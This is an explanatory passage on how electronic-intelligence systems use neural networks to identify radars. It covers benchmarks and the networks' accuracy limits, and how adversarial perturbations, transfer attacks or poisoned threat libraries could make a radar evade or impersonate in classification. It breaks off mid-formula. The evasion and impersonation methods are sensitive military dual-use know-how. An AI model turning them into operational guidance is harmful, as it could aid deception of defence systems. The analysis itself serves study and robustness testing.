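# Adversarial vulnerability of neural radar recognition in electronic intelligence

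## How does electronic intelligence identify a radar?

Electronic intelligence (ELINT) is the collection and analysis of non-communication signals, chiefly those of radar, to learn what emits them. A radar has to transmit to work, and anyone with a suitable receiver in the path of the beam can record the transmission. The signal travels only one way to reach that receiver, while the radar depends on a much weaker echo that has travelled out and back. The receiver can therefore often detect the radar well before the radar can detect the aircraft or ship carrying the receiver. From the frequency, length, spacing and internal structure of the pulses, analysts and their software work out what kind of radar sent them, what it was doing and, sometimes, which individual radar it was.

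For decades, analysts identified radars using hand-written rules. Neural networks now do part of this work. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) drew on more than 600 papers, most of them from the previous five years, and includes a section on recognizing radar emitters. A small, calculated change to the input can make a trained network give a wrong answer, and a radar's designers and operators control much of that input. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this weakness matters in practice. *Physics-Guided Deep Metric Learning with Continuous Time Embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) points out that secrecy and export rules keep operational intercepts out of open research, which therefore relies heavily on simulated pulses.

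### Three users of the same signal

In ELINT proper, analysts may study a recording for days or months to produce knowledge for later use, such as a description of a new radar, a corrected parameter range, or an entry in the threat library. The threat library is the stored table of known emitters that other systems match their intercepts against. Electronic support measures (ESM) intercept and identify emitters in real time for a commander who has to act on the result. A radar warning receiver has the narrower job of telling an aircrew within seconds that a dangerous radar is illuminating them.

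The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) describes three practical differences between the two real-time systems, ESM and warning receivers. ESM systems frequently record data for future use, which few warning receivers do. They also put more emphasis on locating the emitter accurately, while a warning receiver usually gives a rough position. Warning receivers sometimes start countermeasures directly, which ESM systems seldom do. The same antenna may serve more than one of these purposes, and an intercept that a commander used in the morning can go to an ELINT analyst that afternoon. If an analyst enters a wrong parameter range in the library, the error reaches every warning receiver that uses that library.

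### From a pulse to a line of numbers

When a pulse from an unfamiliar radar arrives, the antenna turns it into a voltage, the receiver shifts it to a lower frequency, and a converter samples it. Software then decides whether the samples contain a pulse. A common detector compares the power at each moment with the average power shortly before and after, and declares a pulse where the ratio passes a threshold. Because the comparison adjusts to the local noise, the rate of false alarms stays roughly constant. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a detector of this family to build a public collection of radar pulses. The receiver delivered 120 million complex samples a second, each a pair of numbers that together give amplitude and phase, so a pulse of 10 microseconds (µs) fills 1,200 samples.

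The next step discards nearly all of this. The receiver measures a few properties of each pulse and records them in a pulse descriptor word (PDW), which in its standard form holds the time of arrival, frequency, width, direction and amplitude. Wilson, in *It's a Complex World 'Radar Deinterleaving'*, an engineering paper on sorting these records, allots 16 to 31 bits to each parameter and uses a 160-bit PDW in one example. Even in that compact form, 50-nanosecond pulses that fill 80% of the time would need a data link of 2.5 gigabits a second.

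A radar can mislead the later stages only by changing what the PDW records. Changing the phase within a pulse has no effect on software that works on PDWs if the frequency, width and arrival time stay the same. A network that classifies pulses one at a time is also unaffected by changes in the spacing between them.

Some of the most useful properties can be measured only across several pulses. One is the pulse repetition interval (PRI), the time between successive pulses from one radar, which a receiver can measure only after grouping that radar's pulses together. The same is true of how the radar scans its beam. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division grades each parameter from 0 (not useful) to 2 (very useful) at different stages of processing. Direction scores 2 for separating mixed pulses but 0 for identifying the emitter, since a bearing shows only where a radar is. Scan rate and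 type score 0 for separating pulses and 2 for identification. Frequency and PRI score 2 at both stages. A radar's designer can choose its frequency, PRI and scan, but not its bearing from the receiver, so the parameters most useful for identifying a radar are also the most open to manipulation.

### Sorting two radars by hand

Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together in one stream, ordered by time. Deinterleaving sorts this stream into one pulse train per emitter. The table lists eleven PDWs from two invented radars.

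| Pulse | Arrival (µs) | Frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Bearing (°) | Amplitude (dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6,200 | 2.0 | 41 | −57 |
| 2 | 240 | 6,241 | 1.2 | 58 | −58 |
| 3 | 540 | 6,240 | 1.2 | 57 | −57 |
| 4 | 600 | 6,201 | 2.0 | 42 | −56 |
| 5 | 960 | 6,200 | 1.2 | 58 | −55 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 6,200 | 2.1 | 41 | −58 |
| 7 | 1,260 | 6,201 | 1.9 | 59 | −54 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 6,199 | 2.0 | 40 | −57 |
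| 9 | 1,680 | 6,261 | 1.3 | 58 | −57 |
| 10 | 1,980 | 6,260 | 1.2 | 58 | −58 |
| 11 | 2,100 | 6,200 | 2.0 | 41 | −56 |

The gaps between pulse arrivals (140, 300, 60, 360 µs and so on) show no pattern. Sorting the pulses by frequency gives seven near 6,200 MHz, two near 6,240 and two near 6,260. This suggests three radars, but the gaps within the group of seven are still irregular. Sorting by width works better but puts pulse 7 with the wrong radar, because a reflection arrived on the tail of that pulse and stretched it. Sorting by amplitude doesn't separate the radars because their amplitudes overlap.

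Sorting by bearing separates the pulses into two groups. Pulses 1, 4, 6, 8 and 11 come from about 41° and are always 500 µs apart, so they belong to a radar with a constant PRI on one frequency. The other six come from about 58°, with gaps of 300, 420, 300, 420 and 300 µs. This second radar alternates between two intervals, which engineers call stagger, and its pattern repeats every 720 µs, its frame period. It also changes frequency after every second pulse, which is why the first sort failed.

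The textbook *ELINT* explains that bearing works so well because it depends on the emitter's position, not on the design of its signal. A radar can change its frequency between pulses but cannot move several degrees across the horizon in half a millisecond. How well bearing separates radars depends on the receiver. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division gives a typical error of 3 to 10 degrees for the simple direction finding in most warning receivers, and 0.1 to 3 degrees for systems that compare the phase at several antennas. Either can easily separate two radars 17 degrees apart, but the warning receiver could not separate two that are 2 degrees apart, and the analyst would have to rely on frequency, pulse width and timing again.

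Software can sort pulses by radar in several ways. Wilson describes a method that adds each new pulse to the most similar cluster of earlier pulses, using a weighted distance over frequency and duration, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Wilson excludes amplitude because it varies too much. The method suits radars with steady parameters. A radar whose parameters wander can produce several clusters, and in a dense environment these fill the memory, so a second pass has to merge nearby clusters. Other methods collect the time differences between pulses in a histogram and look for peaks at the likely pulse repetition intervals.

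Agnihotri and Kaur use a neural network to sort pulses by emitter. The network turns each PDW into a list of 128 numbers, and is trained to place lists from the same emitter close together and lists from different emitters far apart. A clustering algorithm then finds the groups without needing to know how many radars there are. In one synthetic test, marking each pulse with its arrival time instead of its position in the sequence raised the F1 score (which combines missed and wrong assignments, and is 1 when there are none) from 0.37 to 0.87, so timing evidently carries much of the information. On the full synthetic benchmark, whose files contain up to 110 transmitters, the best version reached only 0.58. Speed is also a limit. The whole process handled a little over 15,000 PDWs a second, with most of the time spent on clustering, while a wideband receiver may face up to a million pulses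 a second, according to the US Navy handbook. Sorting mistakes also affect every later stage, because a classifier given a mixture of two radars' pulses cannot assign it a single correct label.

### What is inside the pulse

Once the pulses are sorted, an analyst can examine the samples for intrapulse modulation, the deliberate change of frequency or phase within a pulse. Radars use it to combine long range with fine range resolution, not for concealment. A plain pulse of duration τ separates two targets in range only if they are at least cτ/2 apart, where c is the speed of light. For a 10 µs pulse, that is 1,500 metres. A shorter pulse separates targets better but carries less energy, so it doesn't reach as far. The resolution of a modulated pulse is c/2B, where B is its bandwidth, so a long pulse can still separate close targets. The longer of the two waveforms in *BladeSEI* lasts 50 µs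 and sweeps through 40 MHz, which would give a radar a nominal resolution of 3.75 metres. The radar achieves this by correlating the echo with a stored copy of the pulse it sent, a process called pulse compression.

That waveform uses linear frequency modulation, or a chirp, in which the frequency rises or falls at a constant rate throughout the pulse. A Barker code varies the phase instead. The transmitter divides the pulse into equal segments, called chips, and inverts the wave in some of them. The Barker code of length 5 is + + + − +. Sliding a copy along the original, multiplying the overlapping chips and adding the products gives 5 when the two line up and at most 1 in magnitude elsewhere, so an echo produces one sharp peak. The longest known Barker code has 13 chips.

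Polyphase codes allow more than two phases and can be much longer. The Frank code of order 4, for example, has sixteen chips in four groups. The phase stays constant through the first group, then advances by 90° per chip in the second, by 180° in the third and by 270° in the fourth. A phase that advances faster and faster amounts to a rising frequency, so the Frank code is a stepped version of a chirp, and a classifier can easily confuse the two. Costas hopping divides the pulse among several frequencies and uses each once, in an order such as 2, 4, 3, 1. The designer picks the order so that a copy shifted in time and frequency coincides with the original in at most one place, which keeps the radar from confusing range with speed.

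Many classifiers work on a time-frequency image, which shows how the signal's energy is spread over time and frequency. A chirp appears as a sloping line, Costas hopping as scattered dashes, and a Barker code mostly as a horizontal band with disturbances where the phase flips. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, formally define the task as a choice among hypotheses. Each candidate modulation would produce certain observations when combined with noise and unknown conditions such as Doppler shift, timing error and reflections. The classifier has to pick the modulation that most likely produced the actual observation. Their radar model describes an echo from a target, but an ELINT receiver picks up the outgoing pulse directly, so it has to handle noise, Doppler shift and reflections but not the target's scattering.

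Modulation also makes it possible to build low probability of intercept (LPI) radars, whose signals are hard for others to detect and recognise. Suppose one pulse lasts 1 µs at 100 kilowatts and another lasts 100 µs at 1 kilowatt, so both carry a tenth of a joule. If a code gives the long pulse a bandwidth of 1 MHz, the radar still resolves 150 metres, as it would with the short one, and its detection range hardly changes because it collects the same energy from the echo. A receiver without the code cannot add up the energy in this way. It has to find a signal with a hundredth of the peak power, and if it relies on peak power alone, its range against the radar shrinks to a tenth. LPI radars usually also have antennas that leak little power sideways and transmitters that use no more power than the task needs. An interceptor can still detect them by averaging over longer periods or getting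 closer.

### Four questions about one intercept

Once the system has the pulse train and the modulation, it compares the measurements with the ranges in the threat library and reports one matching entry, several, or none. Specific emitter identification (SEI) sometimes follows, which recognises an individual transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. Research papers use "radar recognition" for various tasks in this chain, and the term covers at least four different questions. The table gives the answers for the invented radar at 58°.

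| Question | Main evidence | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which modulation? | The samples of one pulse | A chirp |
| Which radar type? | Frequency, width, PRI pattern, scan | Coastal surveillance radar, type K |
| Which work mode? | How the pulses and the beam change over time | Searching |
| Which individual transmitter? | Hardware imperfections within the samples | The third unit of type K |

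Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Hundreds of unrelated radars use chirps, so recognizing a chirp does not identify the radar. A multifunction radar may search with one waveform and track with another, so its modulation and PRI can both change while its type stays the same. The distinction also determines what counts as deception. If a radar's operator switches from a chirp to a Barker code, a modulation classifier that reports the Barker code is correct, but a type classifier that reports a different radar has been fooled.

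The last question is the most delicate. White and colleagues tested it with twelve software-defined radios of one model, which transmitted radar waveforms in an echo-free chamber. With the signal 25 decibels (dB) above the noise, their best network told the units apart almost perfectly, with an average F1 above 0.98. At 10 dB the score fell to 0.71 on a plain pulse and 0.57 on a chirp, and at 0 dB it was little better than chance. The transmitters were not actual radars, and the team had set each unit's filters narrower than the chirp to bring out the differences between units. It also trained and tested the network on a single receiver channel in a single session.

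### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed deliberately, usually slightly, so that a trained model errs. Let f be the classifier, x the input (the samples of a pulse, say, or a series of PDWs) and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars denote a measure of the change's size, and ε is the limit on that size. The limit is there because the definition assumes that y remains the correct label after the change. In image recognition, where most of this research began, the limit is meant to keep the change too faint for a person to notice. No person looks at most radar pulses, so for a radar the limit should ensure that the radar can still function with the altered signal. Much of the literature uses a simpler measure, the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the added change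 divided by the power of the original signal, expressed in decibels. At −20 dB, the change has one hundredth of the signal's power.

The best-known way to find δ is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

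x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input element. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every element by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

For example, suppose a classifier multiplies the input x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1) by the weights (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5) and adds the products. A positive total means "chirp" and a negative one means "Barker". Here the total is 0.95, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.72 for "chirp", the correct label. The gradient of the loss is (−0.28, 0.56, −0.14, 0.42), with signs −, +, −, +. Changing each input number by ε = 0.2 in the direction of the matching gradient sign gives (0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3). The total drops to −0.05, and the classifier's answer changes to "Barker".

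There are sixteen ways to choose four signs, and only the calculated choice flips the answer in this example. Random noise of the same size would therefore fail fifteen times out of sixteen. The calculated change succeeds because its four small effects all push the same way, whereas the effects of noise partly cancel. The change in this example is large, with about a third of the signal's power (−4.6 dB), but a smaller one can work when there are more inputs. If a classifier gave equal weight to each of 1,200 samples, a calculated change would move the total about 35 times as far (the square root of 1,200) as noise of the same power typically does. Good accuracy in noise is therefore not evidence that a classifier can resist attack.

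The calculation above is a white-box attack, meaning that it requires full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. Against a foreign ELINT system, that would take a stolen or captured copy of the software, so researchers use white-box attacks mainly to find the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't know the target model and instead trains a substitute network, called the surrogate, on whatever similar data are available. The attacker then computes the change on the surrogate and relies on the same change also fooling the target. This sometimes works because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, but it is unclear how similar an attacker's data would be to those in a secret library.

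Attacks also differ in their goal. Evasion means causing any wrong answer, so the operator of the radar at 58° succeeds if the receiver reports anything but type K. Impersonation means causing one chosen wrong answer, such as the label of a civilian navigation radar. It is generally harder because the altered input has to fall among the inputs that produce that label. Impersonation is harder still when the attack is transferred from one network to another, because both networks can misclassify the same altered pulse but give it different wrong labels.

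## How accurate are neural classifiers when nobody is attacking them?

Neural classifiers of radar signals make many mistakes without any attack. Noise distorts pulses, receivers miss some pulses and record others that no radar sent, and some radars never appeared in the training data. Only the errors that an attack adds to these count as its effect.

Published accuracies range from about 30% to above 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the number of classes, the noise level, and the simulator that produced the signals, rather than from differences between networks.

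### Three kinds of input

Before neural networks, engineers chose signal features by hand, computed them and passed them to a simpler statistical classifier. Huang and colleagues say these methods need little computation but depend on expert knowledge and are inaccurate when the signal is weak. A neural network learns its own features from labelled examples, and what it can learn depends on how the signal is represented.

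One common design converts the pulse into a time-frequency image. Software cuts the pulse into short overlapping stretches, computes the frequencies present in each, and sets the results side by side. A convolutional network then slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a short rising line, and later layers combine the responses into larger shapes. The last layer gives a score to every modulation on the list, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A stretch lasting T seconds cannot separate frequencies closer together than about 1/T, so short stretches blur differences in frequency. Longer stretches reduce this problem but blur changes in time.

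Other networks take the raw samples instead of a picture, which preserves the phase exactly. Some slide one-dimensional filters along the samples. Others, called recurrent networks, process the samples in order and carry a memory from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best-known recurrent type.

Networks of the third kind look for patterns across a sequence of PDWs, without using the signal inside each pulse. They are suited to identifying work modes and working out which pulses belong together. Both recurrent networks and transformers can do this. Transformers compare every pulse in the sequence with every other, so doubling the number of pulses roughly quadruples the computation, which becomes a problem in a busy environment.

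### Naming the modulation

*AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public benchmark for recognising intrapulse modulation. It covers 30 modulation types, half based on frequency and half on phase, with up to 100,000 training pulses and 1,000 test pulses of each. All the pulses are simulated, with random noise added at five signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from +6 to −6 dB. At 0 dB the noise is as powerful as the pulse, and at −6 dB it is four times as powerful.

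The team rebuilt five networks from earlier papers and trained each on all five noise levels together. The table compares the accuracy claimed in the earlier papers, which used private data, with the average accuracy on the benchmark.

| Network | Earlier claim | Benchmark, all 30 types | Benchmark, 15 frequency types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDC-Unet | 91.2% at −10 dB, 12 types | 66.9% | 88.0% |
| ViT | 92.7% at −16 dB, 6 types | 61.2% | 84.1% |
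| LPI-Net | 98.6% at 0 dB, 13 types | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| CDAE-DCNN | over 95% at −9 dB, 12 types | 53.4% | 79.0% |
| STFT-CNN | 96.7% at −6 dB, 6 types | 32.6% | 65.8% |

Even the weakest network did better than random guessing, which would be right 3.3% of the time with 30 types. But the best one, LDC-Unet, classified only 74.3% of pulses correctly at +6 dB and 57.4% at −6 dB.

The earlier claims could still be right despite the benchmark results. The benchmark has more than twice as many classes as any of the earlier tests, and Cocks and colleagues gave all five networks the same kind of spectrogram instead of the images the networks' designers had chosen. When they tried the original transforms on the new signals, the images were distorted. SNR figures from different papers are also hard to compare. If a chirp occupies 5 MHz of a 100 MHz recording, filtering out the noise in the other 95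 MHz can improve its SNR by 13 dB before classification.

Phase codes cause most of the errors. Cocks and colleagues attribute this to the faint traces that phase changes leave in a spectrogram. The choice of image probably makes the problem worse, because each column covers 256 samples, or 5.12 µs at the benchmark's sampling rate. One column therefore mixes about five chips of a 13-chip Barker pulse lasting 13 µs.

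Raw samples avoid that blurring but do not remove the difficulty. Abissamra, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Applied in Automatic Modulation Classification of Radar Signals*, tested two networks on 11 classes from a public simulated collection called DeepRadar2022. Averaged over the classes, their LSTM reached 90% accuracy at an SNR of −2.66 dB and their convolutional network at 1.50 dB. For every class to reach 90%, the LSTM needed 0.83 dB and the convolutional network 7 dB. Both networks recognised chirps and plain pulses well below −7 dB, and both mostly confused the Frank code with the codes named P1 to P4. Like the Frank code, the P codes are stepped versions of a chirp, so a classifier has little to tell them apart by, whatever its input. The LSTM took about twenty times as long per pulse as the convolutional network.

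### Naming the work mode

A work-mode classifier depends on the spacing between pulses, which missing and false pulses distort. If a radar has a constant PRI of 500 µs and the receiver misses one pulse, two correct intervals become a single gap of 1,000 µs. A false pulse between two real ones splits a correct interval into two wrong ones, perhaps 200 and 300 µs. When the receiver misses half the pulses at random, only about half of the remaining gaps are true intervals, even without false pulses.

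Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Radar working mode recognition based on self-attention multi-kernel dilated convolution network*, tested how well a network can cope with this. They simulated an airborne multifunction radar with seven work modes, including several kinds of search, single-target tracking and multiple-target tracking. The network reads the arrival time, amplitude, frequency and width of 512 pulses at a time. Its filters are dilated, so they skip some pulses. Three stacked ordinary filters of length 3 cover 7 consecutive pulses, but with spacings of 1, 2 and 4 they cover 15. The network can then pick up a longer pattern when the nearest pulses are missing or false. A self-attention layer, the component that transformers use for their comparisons, gives more weight to the most useful features.

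The team trained the network on sequences with at most 10% lost and 10% false pulses, to represent peacetime recordings. To represent wartime jamming, it then tested the network on all 36 combinations of lost-pulse and false-pulse rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy averaged 95.11%, ranging from 99.14% on clean sequences to 88.23% with both rates at 50%. Each combination had only 700 test sequences, so chance alone could move the lowest figure by about two percentage points either way.

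The comparison with six established networks is more informative than the average. Five of the six scored above 95% under the conditions used in training, and at low rates of loss the established networks were slightly more accurate than the new design. Their accuracy dropped sharply outside the training conditions, at a different point for each network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks had fitted the training conditions instead of learning what distinguishes the modes. High accuracy under the training conditions therefore did not predict accuracy outside them.

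The new network's errors were also uneven. It mixed up two pairs of modes with similar parameters (two search modes, and a search mode and track-while-scan), but its accuracy on both tracking modes stayed above 90%. In the simulation, the two tracking modes have identical ranges for PRI, pulse width and frequency, and differ in whether the beam visits one target or several, so the network must have separated them largely by how the amplitude changed as the beam moved.

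*TRUST-Net* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a recurrent network that reads the pulse sequence in both directions with dilated filters, and recognises the work mode from PRI, frequency and pulse width. In simulations, its accuracy was 93.71% on sequences with missing pulses, 94.87% on those with false pulses and 89.51% on those with both. In the last case, its lead over competing methods was as small as 1.43 points. The network also estimates how much evidence it has for each mode, so it can output high uncertainty for a distorted sequence, where softmax alone might give a confident wrong answer.

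The percentages do not show which of the two networks is better, because each team simulated its own radars and its own damage. Both teams also assumed perfectly sorted pulses, which a real deinterleaver would not supply.

### Sorting pulses from unknown and agile radars

Deinterleaving is the least accurate of these tasks on public data. Agnihotri and Kaur's network reached the F1 score of 0.58 mentioned earlier on windows of 256 pulses from the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset. The windows contained nine active emitters on average, but the network found 19.4 groups because it split the pulses of many radars across several groups. An analyst reading its output would have seen about twice as many emitters as there were.

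The older histogram method scored 0.44 on the same data, and clustering the raw PDWs without any learning scored no more than 0.38. The network did much better on simpler simulated streams with five emitters, scoring 0.83. That score fell to 0.75 when 30% of the pulses were missing, and to 0.81 when the team added 30% false ones. Missing pulses may have lowered the score more because the clustering algorithm can set aside a stray pulse but cannot restore a missing one.

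Agnihotri and Kaur call their test "open-world", meaning that the network is not given the number of emitters in advance. They trained on the first 70% of the pulses in each of ten files and tested on the last 15%, so the same transmitters could appear in both parts. The test therefore does not measure performance on radars absent from the training data, and the network could well do worse on new types of radar.

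They give no separate scores for steady and agile emitters, but an earlier paper shows how agility makes one radar look like several. Mottier, Chardon and Pascal (2023), in *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances*, simulated three radars, two of which transmitted on several frequencies. A clustering algorithm that used only frequency and pulse width divided their 8,917 pulses into 11 clusters and a group of outliers. It kept the steady radar's pulses together but split those of each agile radar. The receiver made the problem worse by cutting some weak pulses in two and recording widths that were too short.

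Mottier and colleagues addressed this without a neural network. As a radar's beam sweeps past the receiver, all of its pulses grow stronger and weaker together, whatever their frequency. They therefore compared when each cluster was active, weighted by its amplitude, and merged clusters whose timing matched. The radar at 58° in the earlier example used three frequencies in six pulses, so a receiver that could not measure bearing would need to merge that radar's clusters in the same way.

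Agile timing patterns create a different problem, because the software needs enough of the pattern to recognise it. Agnihotri and Kaur kept their windows at 256 pulses, although 128 would have been faster, because a shorter window cannot hold stagger patterns with frame periods over 10 milliseconds. A radar can therefore look irregular just because its pattern is longer than the window.

*Radar Pulse Deinterleaving with Transformer Based Deep Metric Learning* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Agnihotri and Kaur adapted. Agnihotri and Kaur report that the original method scored 0.882 for adjusted mutual information, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping. That test used the Gunn team's own simulator. The two papers use different measures and train their networks differently, but the gap between 0.882 and 0.58 resembles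 the one in modulation recognition, where accuracy also looked much higher on private data.

### Most of the signals are simulated

AIMC-Spec, DeepRadar2022, both sets of work-mode data and all the deinterleaving data are simulated. Because of the secrecy already mentioned, Mottier and colleagues built their own simulator instead of using labelled recordings, and they warn that supervised networks' results depend heavily on the simulator's quality. Zhang and colleagues also had no usable recordings, so they took their parameter ranges from published theses. *RadDet* (2025), which presents a dataset for finding radar signals in a wide frequency band, also cites the scarcity of public, labelled recordings as its motive.

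*The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) went furthest towards filling the gap for PDWs. The dataset has 6,000 pulse trains, with almost 3 billion pulses from 68 types of transmitter. Half of the trains come from a simulated receiver that covers every frequency at once, and half from one that steps through the band and misses whatever lies outside its current 500 MHz. The simulation allowed up to 110 emitters in a test file, although no received train contains more than 90. The simulation also leaves out reflections and keeps the receiver still. In some trains a single emitter sends 99.7% of the pulses, which Gunn and colleagues consider probably exaggerated.

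Conditions in simulated datasets are usually even simpler. AIMC-Spec and the *RF Dataset of Incumbent Radar Systems in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add only white Gaussian noise, the random noise of an ideal receiver. Neither includes receiver imperfections, reflections from hillsides or other signals on the same frequency. A network trained and tested on one simulator's output can also learn patterns specific to that simulator, so its accuracy on real intercepts is likely to be lower.

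The available measured data come from laboratories. In *RadarML Dataset*, Ritchie, White and Hosford (2025) released more than 2 million pulses of seven modulation types, which they had transmitted over the air and recorded on several receive channels. The recordings include the effects of real hardware, but because the team designed the waveforms itself, they do not show how an operational radar scans, changes mode or ages. White and colleagues' recordings have the same limitation.

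### Attacks need a control with random noise

Noise and lost pulses often push an input across a decision boundary, beyond which the classifier gives a different answer. A radar that was absent from training causes a different kind of error, because the classifier must choose a label from a fixed list unless it can answer "unknown". Reporting only the error rate after an attack makes all of these errors look like the result of the attack.

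The remedy is to repeat the test with random noise that has the same power as the calculated change. Let E be the share of wrong answers, δ the attacker's change and n the random noise. Then

effect of the calculation = E(x + δ) − E(x + n), with ‖n‖ = ‖δ‖,

averaged over many pulses and many draws of the noise. The unaltered error rate, E(x), belongs in the report too. On AIMC-Spec at −6 dB, for instance, the best network misclassifies about 426 of every 1,000 pulses before anybody touches them. If it misclassified 600 after an attack, a headline of "60% success" would hide a net gain of 174.

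How much the control matters depends on how clean the original signal was. If a pulse has power S and the receiver's noise has power N, adding random noise of power P lowers the SNR from S/N to S/(N + P). The table gives the result for two perturbation-to-signal ratios.

| SNR before | SNR after adding noise at −20 dB | SNR after adding noise at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 18.8 dB | 9.9 dB |
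| 10 dB | 9.6 dB | 7.0 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.0 dB | −0.4 dB |

At an SNR of 0 dB, adding random noise at −10 dB relative to the signal would lower the accuracy of the best AIMC-Spec network by about half a percentage point, judging by the average slope of its accuracy against SNR. If an attack of the same power caused a large fall, the fall would have to come from how the perturbation was calculated. At 25 dB, the same noise lowers the SNR by 15 dB. A drop of that size turned near-perfect recognition into frequent mistakes in White and colleagues' test of individual transmitters, so an attack at −10 dB that caused the same fall in accuracy would have done no better than random noise.

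For a fair control, the random noise should match the attack in power, occupy the same frequencies and fall in the same part of the pulse. If the attack lies within the radar's own band while the noise covers the whole recording, a filter may remove most of the noise and leave the attack untouched. Some label changes also mislead an analyst more than others. Networks already confuse Frank codes with P1 codes, and an attack that exploits this confusion tells the analyst little that is false. Making a network label a chirp as a Barker code causes a much larger error.

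Power has no direct meaning for an attack on a sequence of PDWs, so the matching control removes, inserts or shifts the same number of pulses by the same amounts, but at random. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that random changes alone can cause failures. Their six rival networks failed when random pulse losses and false pulses went beyond the training conditions.

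## What can a radar change and still do its job?

A radar's operator can alter the signal to confuse a classifier, but the radar's own receiver has to find targets with that same signal. Most changes therefore reduce the radar's range or resolution, or make it take longer to do its job. How much the operator can change the signal also depends on where the change enters the signal and on what the operator knows about the system intercepting it.

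### Who makes the change

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) sorts attacks by where the change enters. The paper studies communication signals, but the distinction also fits radar. The radar can alter its own transmission, a separate transmitter can add energy that combines with the radar's signal at the listener's antenna, or someone with access to the listener's computers can alter the data after reception.

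When a radar alters its own pulses, the change stays exactly aligned with the signal until it reaches the listener. Noise, frequency errors and the listener's filters still affect both, and the radar's own receiver must work with the altered echo. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), which also concerns communications, notes that the attack is much easier when no friendly receiver depends on the signal.

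A second transmitter can send the adversarial signal without changing the radar's own waveform, but the timing is difficult. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that recognise drones by their radio signals. The attacker transmits one waveform in a continuous loop, with at most a tenth of the drone signal's average power. The waveform is designed to work however it lines up in time with the drone's signal. Such a loop would be conspicuous beside a pulsed radar. A radar that sends a 10 µs pulse every millisecond transmits only 1% of the time, so a continuous loop at a tenth of the pulse power would deliver ten times as much energy as the radar. Transmitting only during the pulses would avoid this, but would require knowing when each pulse reaches the listener.

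An attacker with access to the listener's computers faces none of these difficulties and can change each number exactly. Flowers and colleagues consider such attacks less realistic, because the attacker must already have broken into the processing chain. An intruder could also poison the training data so that the network learns the wrong patterns. With write access to the threat library, the intruder could swap two labels without calculating any change to the signal. Many simulations add a change directly to stored samples. Unless they also model the transmitter and the path to the listener, they test an attack from inside the listener's computers, even if the researchers describe a radar sending altered pulses.

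### What the operator knows, and never finds out

The radar's operator knows its waveform exactly and can read published research on recognition networks. But the listener keeps its network's weights, training recordings and threat library secret, and an operator who wants to train a surrogate network has as few operational intercepts to work with as researchers do.

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, assume an attacker who knows the format of the target network's input but not its structure, weights or gradients. Their roles are the reverse of those in ELINT, since a jammer is deceiving a network inside a radar. They tested transfer attacks between nine networks, in all 72 pairings of surrogate and target. To allow for unknown conditions at the receiver, they looked for the change δ that gives the largest average loss:

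maximise E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the surrogate, and T is a random combination of time shift, phase rotation and noise. The limit applies to each sample separately. Averaging over many versions of T makes the change less dependent on one exact alignment. But even the input format of an ELINT system may be secret, so the attacker may not know whether to target the samples or the PDWs.

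The operator also cannot find out which label an ELINT receiver assigned, because the receiver only listens. In earlier communications work that Flowers and colleagues mention, an attacker learned from a receiver's acknowledgements. Suppose an operator has ten candidate waveforms, each with an independent 30% chance of fooling the listener. With access to the listener's labels, the operator would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. Without them, the operator has to pick one and has a 30% chance. Transmitting all ten in turn would not help, because the listener would also receive the seven or so that fail.

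The listener's behaviour is only weak evidence of whether a deception has worked. An aircraft that keeps approaching may have misidentified the radar, or its crew may have identified it correctly and accepted the risk. A listener who has seen through the deception also has good reason not to show it.

### Changing the PRI

A radar finds a target's range from the time its echo takes to return. If the echo arrives after the next pulse has left, the radar can match it to the wrong pulse. The longest range without this ambiguity is

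R = c × PRI / 2.

A pulse repetition interval (PRI) of 1 ms gives a radar a maximum unambiguous range of 150 km, and cutting it to 0.7 ms reduces that range to 105 km. An echo from a target at 120 km takes 0.8 ms to return, so at the shorter PRI it arrives 0.1 ms after the next pulse, and the radar would place the target at 15 km.

Velocity works the other way. The radar measures speed from the change in the echo's phase between pulses, and it cannot tell a shift of more than half a turn from a smaller shift in the opposite direction. The highest speed it can measure unambiguously, towards or away from it, is

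v = λ / (4 × PRI),

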